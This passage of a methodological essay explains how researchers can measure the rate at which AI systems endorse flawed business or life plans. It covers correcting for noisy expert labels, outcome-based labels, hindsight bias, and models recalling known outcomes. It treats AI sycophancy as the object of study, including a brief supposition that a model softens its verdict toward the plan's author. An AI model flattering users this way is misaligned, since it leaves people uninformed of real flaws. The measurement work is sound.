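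The 200 careful labels alone would have given the same rate with a margin of about 9 points. Adding the cheap labels cuts this to about 8. *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose *λ* from the data, and here the best value is about 0.64, which brings the margin to 7 points. Without the cheap labels, the researchers would have needed roughly 370 careful labels to get the same precision. Researchers planning such a study can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to work out how many careful labels they need.

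This method works even if the panel's mistakes are related to the AI system's verdicts, because the researchers compare those verdicts with careful labels on the rechecked plans. But the rechecked plans must be a random sample of the plans under study. If researchers recheck only the plans that split the panel, or reuse careful labels from a batch with a different mix of plans, the adjustment will be wrong.

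The method also assumes that the careful panel's labels are correct. By the earlier calculation, even a panel of 27 startup investors would label 10% of plans differently from a very large panel, and adding investors doesn't correct mistakes they all share. Having the careful panel read the lease would probably improve its labels more than adding experts.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

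Researchers who can't afford a careful panel can try to infer each expert's error rates from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where several observers may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows the right answer. Applied to plans, it works as follows:

1. Give each plan a starting probability of being flawed, such as the share of experts who called it flawed.
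2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate how often each expert says "flawed" about flawed plans and about sound ones. A plan with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a flawed plan and 0.2 of a sound one. Also calculate the overall share of flawed plans.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate each plan's probability from its votes, giving more weight to experts who seem more accurate.
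4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 combines the votes as in the earlier example of one very confident expert against two less confident ones, but uses estimated error rates instead of stated confidence. One accurate expert can therefore outweigh two poor ones.

When the algorithm finishes, *p* is the average probability of being flawed among the plans labelled flawed, and *q* is the average probability of being sound among the rest. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method to business researchers who use several AI models to label the same items and suspect that each model has its own bias.

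*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population gives three independent figures, because the shares of the four possible combinations of results must add up to 100%. The six figures are enough to find six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each population. Each test's error rates must be the same in both populations, and the two tests' errors must be independent.

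They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. An earlier study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

This method would treat the panel as one "test" and the AI system as the other, and estimate eF and eS directly from two batches of plans, such as one from beginners and one from experienced owners. But the experienced owners' mistakes are probably subtler, so the panel's catch rate would differ between the batches.

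Both methods depend on raters making their mistakes independently. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests. Data from the confirmed patients could be used to check only the rate of missed infections, not the rate of false alarms. When raters share a mistake, the methods treat it as the correct label. Suppose two lawyers spot a ruinous clause in a lease and the other ten experts, who can't interpret it, call the plan sound. If the algorithm has estimated that every expert is right 70% of the time, it puts the odds that the plan is sound at (0.7/0.3)⁸, or almost 900 to 1. It then counts the lawyers' correct votes as errors and gives their votes on every other plan less weight.

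*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it has each judge's true accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in 1,000. More complex models can account for shared errors, but researchers generally need to know in advance which raters share them, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains.

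### Bounds over plausible error rates

Researchers who can't estimate *p* and *q* well can still say which values they consider plausible and report the whole range of results. For the café example, with measured rates of 55% and 75%, the corrected endorsement rate on flawed plans is:

| | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7 | impossible | 40% | 43% |
| *p* = 0.8 | 45% | 47% | 48% |
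| *p* = 0.9 | 51% | 52% | 52% |

The first cell is impossible because those values would require the AI system to endorse 102% of sound plans. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving such combinations out of a sensitivity analysis. Chance variation in the measured rates could produce a result slightly above 100%, but one far above 100% means the assumed error rates are wrong. The possible combinations in these ranges give rates from 36% to 52%.

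In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) confine an AI judge's error rates to intervals based on a small set of human labels, then find the single failure rate that best fits all the data. In their tests, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But intervals that exclude the true error rates bias the result, so a panel's supporters and critics could reach different answers from the same votes by choosing different intervals.

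### When the panel and the AI system err together

Every figure in that table depends on the assumption that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's verdicts. The following plans have the same measured rates and the same *p* and *q* as the café example, but the AI system tends to misjudge the same plans that the panel misjudges.

| | Plans | AI system endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flawed, really flawed | 80 | 43 |
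| Labelled flawed, really sound | 20 | 12 |
| Labelled sound, really sound | 70 | 53 |
| Labelled sound, really flawed | 30 | 22 |

The system endorses 65 of the 110 flawed plans, or 59%. The raw rate of 55% was slightly too low, and the correction lowers it further, to 47%. The correction also makes the system's judgement look far better than it is, because the corrected difference in endorsement rates between sound and flawed plans is 40 points and the true difference is 13.

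The measured rates would not reveal the overlap, but the researchers can add it to the sensitivity analysis as a further unknown, *d*. Suppose the AI system's endorsement rate is *d* higher for flawed plans that the panel missed than for those it caught, and *d* lower for sound plans that the panel rejected than for those it passed. The researchers add (1 − *p*)*d* to mF, subtract (1 − *q*)*d* from mS, and use the original formulas to get the rates on correctly labelled plans. They then average in the mislabelled ones.

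| Overlap (*d*) | Flawed plans endorsed | Sound plans endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 47% | 87% |
| 10 points | 54% | 79% |
| 20 points | 60% | 71% |
| 30 points | 67% | 62% |

An overlap of 12 points is enough to cancel the correction, and at about 27 points the AI system is no better than chance at telling sound plans from flawed ones. A random sample judged by a careful panel would show roughly how large the overlap is. Without such a sample, the researchers should publish the whole table.

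They can also find bounds on the true rate without assuming anything about overlap. Of the 55 endorsements in the "flawed" pile, at most 20 went to sound plans, so between 35 and 55 went to flawed ones. In the "sound" pile, between 5 and 30 endorsements went to flawed plans. In total, flawed plans received between 40 and 85 endorsements out of a possible 110, so the true rate is between 36% and 77%.

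The same reasoning applies to published figures. On the ELEPHANT benchmark, AI systems sided with 42% of the people a Reddit crowd had blamed. If the crowd was wrong about 10% of those people, the rate for the 90% it rightly blamed is between 36% and 47%, no matter which people it was wrong about.

### Corrections for AI judges

Recent research on these corrections mostly concerns AI judges, which mark other AI systems' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a judge's marks and calculates an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI replies, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials but were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges tested was accurate enough on this benchmark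 to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human votes alone.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate has also been found to stay unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the checked sample and the test, while prediction-powered inference does not. However, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is more precise.

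Fiedler warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors about every AI system. He compared two small AI models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that ruled out a tie. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Tuned prediction-powered inference used separate human labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

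Some researchers already use such corrections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were the same throughout.

None of these papers corrects the rate at which an AI system endorses people's plans. They estimate quantities such as accuracy, win rates and failure rates, where the errors to correct are in the judge's marks. With plans, researchers can count the system's endorsements exactly, and the errors are in the labels that sort the plans by quality. One set of careful labels can therefore serve for every AI system that reads the same plans. However, the panel's mistakes will overlap more with some systems' mistakes than with others', which could distort a comparison much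 as in Fiedler's example.

### What to report

Researchers should choose their plausible error rates before they see the AI system's verdicts, then report four things. For the café example, these would be:

1. **The raw rates.** The AI system endorsed 55 of 100 plans labelled flawed and 75 of 100 labelled sound.
2. **The assumed label errors and their source.** An earlier check of 50 plans from each pile of a similar batch gave *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, and the correction assumes no overlap between the panel's mistakes and the AI system's.
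3. **The corrected rates with their intervals.** The system endorses 47% of flawed plans (31% to 63%) and 87% of sound ones (70% to 100%).
4. **The error level at which the conclusion would reverse.** The claim that the system endorses more than a quarter of flawed plans fails if *p* is below 0.58. The claim that it endorses sound plans more often than flawed ones fails if the overlap exceeds 27 points.

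The interval should account for chance variation in both the endorsements and the estimates of *p* and *q*. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly. A bootstrap is a common alternative. The researchers draw new random samples from their plans and from the checked plans, repeat the whole calculation thousands of times, and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

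Readers who distrust the panel can use the reversal level to judge the claim for themselves. Someone who thinks that experts wrongly reject many unusual plans might put *p* at 0.7, which lowers the corrected rate to 40%. That is still well above 25%, but with only 100 plans in each pile, the interval includes 25% once *p* falls to about 0.72. To make the claim to this reader, the researchers would need more plans or better labels.

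## Can past plans with known results replace expert labels?

Every correction described so far needs somebody to decide which plans are really flawed. Past plans with known results seem to avoid that problem. Researchers don't need to pay a panel to find out whether a café is still trading three years after it opens. They could show an AI system the original plans and count how many of the failed ones it endorses.

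Results depend on luck as well as on a plan's quality, so they are a rather poor way to tell sound plans from flawed ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 plans are sound, and that sound plans succeed 40% of the time and flawed ones 10%. On average, 75 plans would fail, and 30 of those would be sound.

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Flawed plans | 5 | 45 | 50 |
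| All plans | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Only 45 of the 75 failures were flawed plans, so *p* is 0.6. Of the 25 successes, 20 were sound, so *q* is 0.8. The outcome labels are wrong for 35 of the 100 plans. By the earlier estimate, one startup investor would mislabel 33% and a panel of four 23%, though those figures only measure disagreement with a very large panel.

With these outcome labels, a perfect adviser, who endorses every sound plan and no flawed one, would appear to endorse 40% of the bad plans. It would also endorse 50 plans although only 25 plans succeeded, so half of its correct endorsements would count as excess in the overall gap.

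Outcome labels do have one advantage over a panel's, which is that errors caused by bad luck are unrelated to the AI system's verdict. If a burst pipe closes a café, its sound plan is labelled a failure, but the system that read the plan could not have foreseen the leak. Such errors average out over many plans. An AI system that endorses 50% of flawed plans and 90% of sound ones would endorse 66% of the failures and 82% of the successes, and researchers would need about 270 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the panel of four, they would need about 130, provided the panel's mistakes were also unrelated to the system's. If old plans are easy to collect, gathering 270 of them may be easier than having the panel judge 130.

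Recovering the 50% from the 66% is harder, because the correction requires *p* and *q*, which depend on how often sound plans succeed. Nobody can measure that without first knowing which plans are sound.

### What counts as success

A stricter definition of success makes a failure less informative. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,000 anonymized profiles of startup founders, mostly American. It counts founders as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on the stock market for more than $500 million. Unsuccessful founders raised a little money at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. A founder whose company sold for $50 million fits neither definition.

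Successes make up 9% of the profiles, but only 1.9% of comparable startups in the real world. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and that sound plans succeed 3% of the time and flawed ones 0.8%, which gives the 1.9% average. Then 51% of the failures would come from flawed plans, so labeling failed plans as flawed would be barely more accurate than guessing.

Chen and colleagues had nine AI systems predict which founders would succeed. Their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about half of the founders, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for about one in 200. Of the founders Gemini picked, 13% succeeded, compared with 59% of DeepSeek's. The systems' predictions were about people rather than plans, because the profiles described schools and jobs but included no business plans. The results still show that AI systems differ widely in how often they predict success.

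The state of the market also affects outcome labels. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) followed 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products and others vote on them. A launch counted as a success if the company raised a Series A, usually its first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. Only 528 did. The success rate fell from 1.29% for launches in 2020 to 0.50% for those in 2022. The researchers attribute the fall to the end of a funding boom, and founders' planning probably didn't worsen that much in two years.

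### Missing, changed and abandoned plans

Researchers can only use the results they can find. About 80% of the Product Hunt launches with a working website had no entry in the company database that Ihlamur and colleagues used, and they counted all of these launches as failures. They also counted any profitable company whose owners never wanted outside investors as a failure. A café that supports its owner for 20 years would be a failure by their standard and by that of *VCBench*.

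In other cases, records of failures are missing. A café that closes within three months may leave no record beyond an unpaid bill, and its owner has little reason to answer a survey. If the worst plans disappear first, the failures researchers find will include too many sound plans, and *p* will be even lower than 0.6. Missing failures have already misled people who test AI systems on the stock market. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a project called FINSABER tested AI trading strategies over 20 years of data and found that they no longer beat the alternatives once it removed biases, including the survivorship bias that comes from testing only on companies that still exist.

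People also change their plans. If a café owner renegotiates her lease in the first month, her success is weak evidence of the quality of the lease in the plan that the AI system read. Researchers would need to record what people actually did and exclude plans that changed substantially. That could bias the sample, since good managers probably change their plans more often than bad ones.

Many plans never produce a result. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, asked people facing a difficult choice how likely they were to make a change, such as leaving a job. Fewer than two-thirds of those who said they were certain to do it had done it two months later. Some people drop a plan because they discover its flaw in time, and a dataset of results will never include those plans.

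### Experts who know the result

Researchers might try to account for luck by asking experts to read each old plan with its result and say whether the plan or bad luck was to blame. Experts find this very hard to do fairly.

One obstacle is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision higher when it turned out well. Baron and Hershey found this in students who judged both versions of every case, but many of the students said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which would have hidden some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The difference in ratings between success and failure grew to between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said the outcome should not count, the difference was 0.64, so telling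 experts to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough.

The other obstacle is hindsight bias, which makes a known result seem more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked what probability others who didn't know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities those others actually gave. Knowing the ending also changed which details people considered relevant. An expert who knows that a café closed may therefore notice the rival across the street and think anyone would have seen the danger.

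Hindsight bias and outcome bias can add up. Hindsight makes a failure look more likely than it was, and outcome bias lowers the plan's rating even when experts are given the odds. Experts should therefore label old plans without seeing the results, and researchers should ask them afterwards whether they recognised any of the businesses.

### AI systems that remember the case

An AI system may also recognise a business. If its training data included news about the company's success, it can endorse the old plan from memory, and researchers will mistake this for good judgement.

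Chen and colleagues measured the risk by asking AI systems to identify 300 successful founders from their profiles. With the profiles unaltered, DeepSeek-R1 identified 17% without web access, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77% with it. The researchers then removed names, places and dates, merged similar industries and replaced exact job lengths with ranges. The rates fell to 1.3% and 15%, respectively. In smaller tests, the systems were about a third as likely to recognise unsuccessful founders as successful ones. This imbalance inflates an AI system's score, because the system recognises more of the plans it should rate highly.

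An AI system can also use what it remembers without naming anyone. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking for the result without giving any information from the time, and allowing "unknown" as an answer. An AI system that still gives an answer must be drawing on its training. Another test compares real items with invented twins that resemble them. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), an AI system playing a person rated well-regarded real items above their twins, even in trials where the person claimed not to know the item. Researchers could write a twin of each famous startup's plan. If an AI system endorses the real plans more often than the twins, it is probably using what it remembers.

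Telling an AI model to ignore what it knows about outcomes doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training data ended and some after. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also looked at questions settled in the last months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 on them (lower is better), against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On later questions the two were about equally good.

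Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because more than 98% of it made no reference to later events, even though the forecasts still benefited from them. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone studying small firms. A model has probably seen far less text about a neighbourhood café than about an election.

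Disguising the plans helps, but it removes information that a fair judge would use. A café plan, for example, is hard to judge without its street. *MemGuard-Alpha* cites research on financial forecasts in which removing information did more harm than the model's memory. A third approach is to weaken the model's memory itself. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, did this for stock trading, and the average return on past data fell by 67.1% for the model that changed most. For the three larger models, results in 2025 stayed close to their results without the method.

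The cleanest remedy is to use plans made after the AI system's training data ended, and this can change the conclusions considerably. When *Proof of Time* (2026) moved a test of scientific forecasts past the cutoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 17.7 percentage points while several other models gained ten or more, although the newer cases may also have differed in difficulty. The drawback is that results can take years to arrive. *VCBench* counts a company as a failure only after eight years, and by then the AI system that made the forecast will probably be out of use. Researchers who want clean results soon have to choose outcomes that are decided within weeks.

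### A forecasting tournament on Kickstarter

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) studied 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. All the projects had launched after the AI models' training data ended. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the amount raised so far. The researchers published everyone's forecasts before the campaigns closed.

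Each of 19 AI models read the 30 projects in pairs and chose the one it predicted would raise more money. Each model saw every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons (30 × 29), and the number of wins determined a project's rank. A group of 346 managers recruited online made three of these comparisons each, and their choices were combined into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, so that they couldn't consult an AI system.

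| Forecaster | Correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best AI model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, joint ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Several other AI models exceeded 0.60. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, so adding the human made the forecast worse.

Gemini's lead over the managers is clear, but its lead over the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top score among that many is usually due in part to a little luck. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, the correlations were somewhat lower, though Gemini and the GPT-5 models stayed among the strongest. Three investors are too few to represent their profession, especially since one did no better than guessing.

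The managers did much better by another measure. Their five favourites raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites and 19% for a random choice. They ranked the mediocre projects badly but identified the big winners, which is what matters when choosing where to invest.

The published list of projects suggests a simple explanation for part of the AI models' success. Seventeen of the 30 projects were apps, software or websites, and together they raised less than 5% of the money. A forecaster who only ranked the other 13 above those 17 would have had a correlation of about 0.63, higher than all three investors and close to the leading AI models. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, so this doesn't prove that the models used it. But a model trained on a lot of text about crowdfunding may well have learned that backers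 prefer gadgets, which wouldn't help it judge a lease.

The amount of money a plan raises is also a poor measure of whether the plan is sound. A founder who prices a gadget below what it costs to make may attract thousands of backers and then go bankrupt delivering it. Csaszar and colleagues themselves call fundraising an incomplete measure of how a venture performs.

AI models have done less well at forecasting other events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on prediction-market questions that were settled after the models were trained. Without internet access, the best models barely beat a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of such events. The tournament therefore shows that AI models can out-forecast some experienced people on one kind of question, but not that they can do the same for cafés.

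### When the AI system is the better judge

Still, the possibility matters for anyone who uses a panel to grade AI systems. Suppose that an AI system judges 85% of plans correctly and a panel 77%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 31% of the plans, and the AI system will be right in 63% of those disagreements. If researchers count every disagreement as the AI system's error, they will measure its accuracy as 69%, and a less accurate system that copies the panel's mistakes will get a better grade.

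Panels may still be useful for measuring excess endorsement. The tournament made each model choose between two projects at a time, so a model that would have told all 30 founders to go ahead could still have won. A model that forecasts well may also soften its verdict when the person asking wrote the plan. And experts who forecast badly can still spot a dangerous clause in a lease.

Researchers should worry about a panel's objections when they are forecasts, such as "not enough people will come". If an AI system has a better record than the panel on forecasts of the same kind, researchers should wait for the result instead of treating the panel's forecast as the right answer.

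### Coin tosses and major life changes

Personal plans rarely have a result as definite as a closed café. Comparing people who left their jobs with people who stayed doesn't help much either, because the two groups differed beforehand. Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, avoided this problem by letting chance decide. In 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin, and he analysed 22,511 tosses. Among the important questions, the most common was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), and 893 people asked whether to start a business. Levitt surveyed the website's users two and six months after their tosses.

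On important questions, about 56% did what the coin said, where 50% would mean that it had no influence. People whom the coin told to make a change were 11 percentage points more likely to make one. Six months later they were also slightly happier on average. Levitt's method divides the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour:

effect of the change = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

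His estimate is 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. It comes from dividing the difference in happiness between the two groups by about 0.11, so that difference must have been only about a quarter of a point. The division assumes that the toss affects happiness only through the decision. If just being told to change raised people's reported happiness by a tenth of a point, that would account for about 0.9 of the 2.15 points.

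Levitt discusses other weaknesses. His participants were mostly fans of his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, tended to be young, male and highly educated, and reported their own happiness and actions. In the working paper of the same name, Levitt (2016) used reports from participants' friends to compare response rates to the two-month survey. About 86% of those who had followed the coin replied, against 80% of those who hadn't, so the survey probably overstates the coin's influence on behaviour. At two months, the estimated effect on happiness was much smaller (0.55) and not statistically significant.

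Even if the estimate is right, it is an average over people undecided enough for a coin toss to sway them. The estimates for particular decisions are much less precise. Quitting a job has an estimated effect of 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Starting a business has an estimated effect of 5.3 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so the true effect could lie anywhere on the scale.

In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release, Levitt draws from his results the rule of thumb that people who can't decide should choose the change. An AI system that followed this rule would endorse every undecided person's plan to quit, including the plan of a nurse whose visa runs out after a year. On Levitt's figures, its users might be happier on average, but it would endorse every flawed plan it was given. The nurse needs to know about the problem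 with her visa, and she can't learn that from an average. A six-month follow-up is also too short to judge a plan that is meant to use up three years of savings.

The study is more useful for checking experts' general attitude. If a panel labels most plans to leave a job as flawed, and people who leave after a coin toss tend to be glad they did, the panel may be too cautious. Researchers could then reread the panel's objections to see how often the experts named a specific problem.

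### Using results and panels together

Results are more informative when researchers also find out why a plan failed. Of the 75 failures in the opening example, 30 came from sound plans and 45 from flawed ones. Suppose the records show that unforeseeable events, such as two years of roadworks or a fire, caused 20 of the failures from sound plans and five of those from flawed plans. Leaving out those 25 cases raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.8.

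Whoever sorts the failed plans knows how they ended, so hindsight can bias the sorting. A panel that reads the same plans without seeing the results helps guard against this. If three experts wrote "the rent rises by 40% in year two", and the owner later says that the new rent closed her café, the flaw was visible from the start. If no expert mentioned the cause, it was either hard to foresee or something the panel tends to miss, and a specialist can review the plan again.

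Results can also help settle disagreements between a panel and an AI system. Among the plans that the panel labelled flawed, researchers can compare those the system endorsed with those it didn't. If every label is right and the flawed plans are all about equally bad, the two groups should succeed equally often. If 23% of the labels are wrong, the plans endorsed by the system in the opening example would succeed about 20% of the time and the others about 12%. That gap suggests that some of the endorsements the panel disagreed with were good advice, though it could also mean that the system endorsed the plans with milder flaws. Researchers would need more than 500 plans labelled flawed to detect the gap reliably, so they should start recording results as soon as the panel has finished.
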